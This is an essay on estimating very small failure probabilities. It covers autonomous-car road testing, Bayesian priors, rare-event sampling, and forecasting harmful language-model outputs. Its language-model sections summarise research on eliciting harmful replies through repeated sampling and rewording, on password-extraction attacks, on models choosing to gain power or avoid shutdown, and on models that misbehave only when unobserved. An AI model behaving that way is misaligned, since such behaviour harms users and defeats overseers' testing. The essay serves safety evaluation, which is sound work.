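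Faster testing is the most useful shortcut. If a simulator ran the controller a thousand times faster than real time, 300 days of actions would take about seven hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulated world is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure. (Simulations can also make rare events artificially common, which saves much more time.)

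They still think their basic message is right, but they object to readers who attribute to them a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. One way to work within such a limit is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety software was better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability. Requirements have still become stricter since then. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and by 2011 the equivalent requirement for a newer British design was 10⁻⁹.

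### How far a car must drive

Fatal car crashes are much more common than airliner failures, so road testing ought to be easier. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out in 2016 how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, the distance without a death must be at least

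ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

which is the rule of three again. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would pass this test only 5% of the time. In practice, people want to know whether self-driving cars are safer, and some deaths will occur along the way. Let H be the human death rate and λ the car's. The distance needed for an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence is approximately

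n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where the 1.645 comes from the confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80%. If the car is 20% safer, this is about 11 billion miles. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very hard to detect. A 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car shown to meet the earlier rate might not have met the later one.

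### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about the 275 million miles in that calculation. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By then it was covering more than 4 million miles a week, according to its blog (Waymo, 2026), so it should have passed 275 million in July.

The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences.

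| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. With three serious crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is at least 85% if the human figure is right.

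Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, though the first row of the table includes them. At the national rate from 2013, about three people would die in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just reach the 95% standard. The national rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets.

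However, Kalra and Paddock's largest figures apply to cars only slightly safer than human drivers. If Waymo reduces deaths by 80% from the national rate, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing some reduction. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that total around the end of 2027.

The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. It drove 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the rule of three puts its rate there below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. It drove only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and the bound of 0.35 is above the human rate of 0.22. So the Atlanta record doesn't rule out that the car is worse than a human driver, although the results elsewhere make that unlikely.

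Outside researchers broadly support the comparison. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at UMTRI, said in Waymo's June announcement that the company now drives enough for direct comparisons with people, and that the consistency between cities strengthens the conclusions. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers, but a higher rate than them in Austin. Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both Austin results may be right, because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

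Critics also object that the data leave out some harms. A Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that such delays could cost lives but rarely appear in the crash reports Waymo has to file. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it may not beat a sober, attentive driver. On the other hand, its figures for serious crashes aren't adjusted for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

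For a catastrophe, the assumption that miles are independent matters more than any of this. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new source of crashes. If an attack or a faulty update could make thousands of cars crash at once, each attack or update would be one trial, and hundreds of millions of ordinary miles would provide very little evidence about that risk.

### Adding evidence from before the test

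Before a car goes on the road, engineers have reviewed the design, tested the parts and built similar products, so they have some reason to think it is safe. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test record, but the assessor first has to supply a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini warn that when failures are rare, the conclusion can depend almost entirely on the prior. An assessor who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure essentially has to believe that before testing begins.

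An engineer who can't describe a whole prior may still be willing to say, "I'm 90% confident that the failure rate is below this figure." *Conservative Bayesian inference* considers every prior that fits such a statement and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops a formal treatment of these partly confident claims. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies a new variant of the method to self-driving cars and aims to use prior knowledge without an optimistic bias.

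Suppose the controller's assessor is 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁹ and says nothing else. The owner wants to be 95% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁸. In the worst case, the 90% all sits at exactly 10⁻⁹, the highest rate the statement allows it. The other 10% sits just above 10⁻⁸, where the controller is unacceptable but a clean record is as likely as it can be for an unacceptable controller. After n clean actions, Bayes' rule gives

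confidence = 0.9(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% when n is about 83 million, so the test takes 83 days instead of 300. The result depends heavily on the first number:

| Prior confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁹ | Clean days needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 94% | 21 |
| 95% | 0 |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the test takes longer than it does under the rule of three, because the method assigns all the remaining doubt to the cases that testing has most trouble ruling out. An assessor who states a prior confidence of 95% instead of 90% no longer needs the test, which saves 83 days.

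It is hard to see how a design review could distinguish between those two numbers. A record of earlier successes could in principle, but Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record is weak evidence. If a method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the assessor began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes therefore justify 90% confidence in the next system, and eighteen justify 95%. But a controller counts as a success only if its p is at most 10⁻⁹, and by the rule of three, showing this for each earlier controller takes three billion clean actions, or more than eight years.

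*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that the method has substantial advantages when a car's design gives good grounds to expect safety before road testing, and that it gives useful conclusions even from limited prior knowledge. The pessimistic prior also prevents an assessor from gaining confidence through an arbitrary choice of curve, but it can't protect against an assessor whose stated 90% is too high.

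In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini suggest another way to use such evidence. Careful design and mathematical proof may show that software probably has no serious faults, even though they don't show that it fails at some particular low rate. If the controller has a 90% chance of having no fault that could cause a catastrophe, the chance that such a fault ever causes one is at most 10%, however long the controller runs. A limit on the risk of each action doesn't provide this kind of lasting bound, because the risk adds up over many actions. But 10% is a large chance of catastrophe, and showing that the chance is much smaller would take much stronger proof.

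### When the software changes

A test record is evidence about the version that was tested. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and points out that their argument assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo's figures combine all its software releases because each release alone has too few miles. The combined figures are a reasonable measure of the service's record so far, but they aren't a test of the version now on the road. Waymo uses a separate safety review to approve each new release.

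An update usually fixes something, but the system may still be less reliable afterwards than its old record showed. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. Some large programs eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to do harm as good. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so fixing one of them would improve reliability very little and could introduce a new fault.

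Reliability growth models don't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues used them to study how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars over 51 months, while the software kept changing. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cautions that these models describe an overall trend, and a particular update can make reliability worse, so each version still needs some road testing.

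If the controller's owner installed an update every 30 days and discarded the old record each time, no version would complete more than 30 million actions. The rule of three would then give a bound of 10⁻⁷, which is the rate of the ruinous controller.

Discarding all the evidence from the old version is too strict if the change is small. Littlewood and Strigini accept that evidence can carry over when engineers change one part at a time and understand how it affects the rest, which is easier if the safety functions run on separate hardware. Even then, the old record can't remove doubts about the change itself. Suppose the owner is certain that the old version had a p of at most 10⁻⁹, but thinks there is a 2% chance that an update raised p above 10⁻⁸. Confidence that the new version's p is at most 10⁻⁸ starts at 98%, however many years the old one ran. With the same pessimistic prior as before,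 it takes 78 clean days to raise that confidence to 99%, and by then a monthly schedule would have produced two more updates.

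## How can the probability of a rare harm be estimated without waiting for it?

An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ occurs about once in a hundred million trials, and estimating that probability with a typical error of 10% takes about a hundred occurrences, so direct testing would need about ten billion trials. *Importance sampling* and *multilevel splitting* make the event more common and then correct the estimate for the change. Both date from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). A third method, based on extreme value theory, measures how close ordinary trials come to the event and extrapolates. Each method can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but each can also greatly underestimate the probability without any sign of error.

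### Importance sampling

Let x be one way that events could unfold, p(x) the probability that the real system produces it, and h(x) a marker that is 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The probability of harm is

P = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Now choose a second distribution, q(x), under which harm is more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

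But the sum is now an average over samples from q instead of p. The tester can therefore draw n samples from q and calculate

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w corrects for this distortion. If q makes a harmful outcome 1,000 times as common as it really is, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every harmful outcome that can really happen.

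For example, a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 5 with a probability P of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling with n samples estimates P with a relative error of about 1/√(nP), so reducing the error to 10% takes n = 100/P, or about 350 million samples.

Suppose the tester instead draws from a bell curve of the same width centred at 5. About half the samples now exceed 5, and the weight of each is the ratio of the heights of the two curves:

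w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

A sample at 5 has a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and one at 6 has a weight about 150 times smaller. The number of samples needed depends on how much the weighted results vary. The average of their squares is e²⁵ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, which is 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, or 6.7 times P². Subtracting 1 from 6.7 gives a relative variance of 5.7 per sample, so getting the error down to 10% takes 5.7 / 0.1², or about 570 samples.

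The number of samples needed barely grows as the event becomes rarer. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸, the threshold is about 5.61, and the same method needs around 640 samples instead of 10 billion. But the tester must know p(x) well enough to calculate the weights, and must know which values of x lead to harm.

That second condition is easy to get wrong. Suppose that values below −4 are harmful too, which adds a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The curve centred at 5 produces such a value about once in 10¹⁹ samples. The tester's 570 samples would still give an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 10%, although the true probability is now 110 times higher. The estimate is still right on average in theory, but only because a sample below −4 would have an enormous weight, and in practice nobody would ever draw one.

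### Multilevel splitting

Splitting needs a measure X of how close a run has come to catastrophe. For the power-grid controller from earlier, this could be the share of the grid's lines that are overloaded. The tester sets levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₙ, where passing the last one is the catastrophe, and writes its probability as a product:

P(X > Lₙ) = P(X > L₁) × P(X > L₂ | X > L₁) × … × P(X > Lₙ | X > Lₙ₋₁)

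The vertical bar means "given that". With eight levels and a one-in-ten chance of reaching each from the one before, the product is 10⁻⁸, even though no single stage is rarer than one in ten.

*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) sets out the procedure. Start, say, 1,000 simulated runs, and suppose that 100 of them reach the first level. Copy each of these ten times at the moment it gets there, and let the 1,000 copies continue with fresh random events. Repeat this at every level except the last. If 100 runs pass the eighth level, the estimate is

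100 / (1,000 × 10⁷) = 10⁻⁸

because copying has multiplied the number of runs by ten, seven times over. If the stages behave independently, these 8,000 partial runs give an error of about 27%. An error of 10% takes about 58,000, compared with 10 billion for plain sampling.

*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) notes that the tester must be able to sample from the situations that arise after each level. A simulator can do this by saving its state and restarting from it with different random numbers, but nobody can return a real power grid to an earlier state.

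*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) points out that the levels are hard to choose in practice. If only one run in 100,000 reaches the first level, 1,000 runs will probably all miss it, and the estimate will be zero. Adaptive versions, introduced in the 2000s, avoid this by setting the levels as they go, for example at the point reached by the tenth of runs that got furthest.

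Even with well-spaced levels, splitting can give a wrong estimate if X measures the wrong thing. Suppose gradual overload causes a collapse with probability 10⁻⁸ per action, while a faulty relay causes one with probability 10⁻⁷ by taking the system past every level at once. Splitting doesn't make the relay fault any more common among the first 1,000 runs, so it will almost certainly miss the fault and give an estimate near 10⁻⁸. The owner would conclude that the controller breaks even, although its true probability of catastrophe is eleven times the break-even point.

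### Rare outputs of language models

Language models are unusually well suited to importance sampling because the tester can calculate the weights exactly. A model calculates a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the exact probability of the whole reply.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods on three very small models. They gave each model random inputs of a fixed kind, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and estimated how often its top choice for the next token would be one particular token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

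To score the estimates, they used the loss

r − ln r − 1, where r = true probability / estimate

An estimate that is 100 times too low has a loss of 94, and one that is 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6. This suits rare catastrophes much better than the Brier score does. For the ruinous controller, whose true probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁷, a forecast of 10⁻⁹ did better than one of 10⁻⁶ under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Under this loss, the forecast of 10⁻⁹ gets 94 and the forecast of 10⁻⁶ gets 1.4. Wu and Hilton could calculate the loss because they had measured the true probabilities. Even those values were rough, since an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would have appeared only about four times in their 4.3 billion inputs.

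Importance sampling did best, and Wu and Hilton tried two versions of it. The first makes each input token more or less likely according to how strongly that token alone pushes the model towards the target output. It can miss an output that appears only when, for instance, the last two tokens match, since neither token has much effect without the other. The second version takes a random walk through whole inputs and can find such combinations. The first version worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models, which suggests that missing the combinations that cause failures becomes a bigger problem as models grow.

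Other methods can estimate the probability without finding an example of the output. The better of these records the model's internal state just before it picks a token, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this gives 4.3 billion artificial records, which are realistic if the two parts are independent. This method beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

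Methods that don't need examples of the harm should sometimes work better than importance sampling. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, so importance sampling would have no examples to weight. We could still estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton are also interested in models that behave badly only when nothing in the input suggests a test. Examples of that behavior could be similarly hard to find.

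All their events were single tokens, whereas Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole replies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first collected the reply each model produces when it always picks the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 random replies to each request.

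| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and over so many tries even rare mistakes by the judge could distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge wrongly flagged replies less often than that, at least for that model, but false alarms may still account for some of the numbers in the last column.

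Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each request by sampling from altered versions of each model that were more likely to give one. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies but also more uneven weights, so they used a tenth of the requests to find the version expected to give the most stable estimates. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

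They report that it matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. But their check is weak for low probabilities, because they compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples, in which a reply with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appears only about once. One harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible with any true probability from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. They also left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful reply. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and the experiment doesn't show whether those are right.

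Even an accurate estimate applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For Phi-4, one request had an estimated probability of 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ as originally worded and 0.19 in its riskiest rewording, about 200,000 times higher. Predicting what will happen after release therefore requires knowing about the riskiest wording users will try.

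### Extending a line through the highest scores

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. Extrapolation can avoid this danger by using a *risk score* that measures how close each input came to causing a failure. The controller had no moderate losses to extrapolate from, but its owner could score how close each action brought the grid to collapse.

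Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed such a method for language models. First they find the probability p that each test query produces a harmful reply. They then convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory says that the highest values in a large sample follow one of three families of curves. In the family that Jones and colleagues assume, called the Gumbel family, the share of queries above a given score falls by the same factor each time the score rises by a fixed amount. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line:

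ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores come from queries with a rarity of roughly one in 100 to one in 1,000. If the line passes through a probability of 10⁻⁸ at one in 100 and 10⁻⁶ at one in 1,000, then a is about −8.0 and b is about −27.9. Each tenfold increase in n then raises the score by 0.29.

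| Number of queries | Score on the line | Forecast probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | −1.76 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ |

The riskiest query in the test had about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, but the forecast for the riskiest of a million queries is about 1 in 340. The forecast can be made even if the test produces no harmful replies.

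Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's own models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They measured each query's risk as the probability that the tested model would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of using only the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

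The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in a whole deployment of up to 500,000 queries, which can be high even when no single query is very risky. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment with whole replies, 75% of forecasts were right about when the riskiest query would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful reply. The method also worked fairly well for choices that would increase an AI system's own power or keep it from being shut down, although these were answers to artificial multiple-choice questions.

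In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt and that users find new applications. They also say that the result depends on which queries happen to be in the test, since only the top ten affect it. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale as their largest extrapolation.

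### When the tail changes shape

The line in the table above describes only the kinds of query in the test. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a different kind, such as one in an unusual language, and has a 50% chance of producing a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, but about ten of those queries would be of the new kind, and the true maximum would be at least 0.5. The forecast would be more than 1,000 times too low, even if the line fit the ten highest scores perfectly.

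Schwarzer and Niekum show that such a forecast can be wrong for several reasons. A kind of input may be missing, as in this example. The tail may also curve. If it is heavier than a straight line implies, the forecast tends to be too low, and if it is lighter, too high. Random noise in the highest scores adds error even when the tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores, this noise makes the forecast slightly too high on average.

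A test of the method on real prompts used those marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The risk score came from the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the line was fitted to the 50 highest of 250 scores, and its forecast of the highest score among 2,050 other prompts was about 60 times too low.

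This result is worse than the one Jones and colleagues had, probably because the prompts were more varied. All the queries about a given substance came from the same instruction to the same model, whereas the WildChat prompts came from many people. The eleven failures aren't independent evidence, since the models may all have struggled with the same unusual prompts. But forecasts have to work for real users, so this test seems the more relevant of the two.

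A better forecasting formula can't help if the test inputs contain no information about the dangerous ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it. This training alone can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run, the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To prevent this, their main method blocks the part of each training signal that would push a score up.

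The first test was a password game, in which a language model with 600 million parameters has to keep a secret word when given prompts designed to extract it. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model to leak less instead reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

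The second setting was a simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal while avoiding traps. Only 0.15% of layouts had traps, the test sets had 96 layouts, and the deployment sets had 1,920. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as from simply training the agent to perform better. After a further statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

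The password result is of limited use because both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters when a leak is that unlikely. The more relevant test used a gentler version of the method, which is meant to straighten the tail while changing the model as little as possible. This version reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Reducing the squared error by a factor of 3.2 leaves the typical error a little more than half as large as before. If the reduction applied evenly, a forecast that was 60 times too low would still be about ten times too low.

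### The distance to 10⁻⁸

The power-grid controller breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁸ per action. Most of this work has been checked only against much more common events.

| Work | What it estimated | Rarest case with a direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One token from a very small model | Probability of 10⁻⁹ |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful replies to one request | Probability of about 10⁻⁴ |
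| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest query in a deployment | One query in 90,000 |
| Schwarzer and Niekum, training experiments | The riskiest input in a deployment | One input in about 2,000 |

Only Wu and Hilton studied probabilities below 10⁻⁸, which was feasible because generating a single token from a tiny model takes little compute. Angell and colleagues would need 10 billion plain samples for a single request to check an estimate of 10⁻⁸ for whole replies with an error of 10%. That is about 3,000 times as many as they drew from each model for all 313 requests combined.

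A probability calculated from inside a model can also be much smaller than any test can confirm. The risk score in the password game covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have scored well by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards. This is good evidence that the training worked, but by the rule of three it shows only that the leak rate on such prompts is below about 1 in 2,700.

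Long tasks make importance sampling harder still, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. If each step's weight has a relative variance of 0.1, independently of the others, the relative variance after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,800. Estimating the average weight with a 10% error then takes about 1.4 million runs. Importance sampling is also harder for an agent that acts in the outside world, because its model supplies the probability of each action, but nobody has exact probabilities for how people, websites and other software will respond.

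If there is a good simulator of the grid, the controller's owner could use importance sampling or splitting to estimate a probability as low as 10⁻⁸ from thousands of runs, and could check the estimate against 10 billion ordinary runs. The check would take about ten days on a simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time. But the result would be the probability of catastrophe in the simulator, where any hazard that its designers left out has a probability of zero.

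## What if the model behind the estimate is wrong?

Simulators aren't the only models that can leave out a hazard. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, conclude that a calculation never gives the probability of a catastrophe, only its probability if the argument behind the calculation is sound. A decision has to allow for the other possibility too:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

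where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it isn't.

Suppose a model gives the power-grid controller from earlier a 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophe per action, comfortably below the break-even point of 10⁻⁸. The owner thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is unsound, and that if it is, each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Then

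P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

which is ten times the break-even probability. About 99% of this total comes from the chance that the model is wrong, so a more reassuring result from the same model would hardly help. If its figure fell from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, the total would fall only from 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.00 × 10⁻⁷.

| Chance that the model is unsound | Total if an unsound model means 10⁻⁴ per action | Total if it means 10⁻⁶ per action |
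|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The controller is worth running in only two of these six cases, although the model gives the same answer in all of them.

Experience can expose some flaws quickly. If a flaw gave every action a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the controller would cause about 100 catastrophes a day. After 100,000 actions without a catastrophe, which take about two and a half hours, the chance that such a flaw exists would fall from 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 20 million, and the total chance of catastrophe per action would be back near 10⁻⁹. The expected harm from running those actions is about 10⁷ units, roughly equal to the benefit the controller produces in the same time. But a flaw that matters only in a heatwave could stay hidden for much longer.

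### How often arguments fail

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Physics may have a lower error rate than medicine, however.

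An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. As an example of calculation errors, Ord and colleagues cite hospitals, where staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Ord and colleagues suggest that careful risk analysts might make one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

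Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the stars have survived. From this, the physicists calculated that the probability of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated limit.

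The argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form, and got a limit of 10⁻¹² per year.

This is good evidence that experts miss flaws. But the repaired limit was 2,000 times lower than the original, and a flawed proof of safety doesn't make a machine dangerous. The formula depends heavily on P(X | ¬A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

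Ord and colleagues work out how low the probability of disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would have to be if the safety argument were flawed. A disaster would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time. If an expected 1,000 deaths were acceptable, the overall probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think assuming a figure that low without an argument is overly bold. A physicist could reply that most flaws would leave the Earth as safe as before, since the collider would still have to create something dangerous that lasts. That seems a decent reply, but it is a judgement about untested physics, and *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008) notes that it isn't clear what the right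 kind of estimate would be.

Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. A flaw could mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of 10⁻⁹ can be too high by at most 10⁻⁹. Their argument also doesn't prohibit dropping a pencil on the grounds that it might somehow end the world, because not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. (Some philosophers would ignore probabilities that small.) They also apply the argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and a report's figure of 10⁻⁹ should stand, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 10⁻⁶, the average is still about 10⁻⁷.

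Some physicists have given far smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of whether the LHC could produce dangerous black holes, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A number that small can only be the probability of a catastrophe assuming the physics is right.

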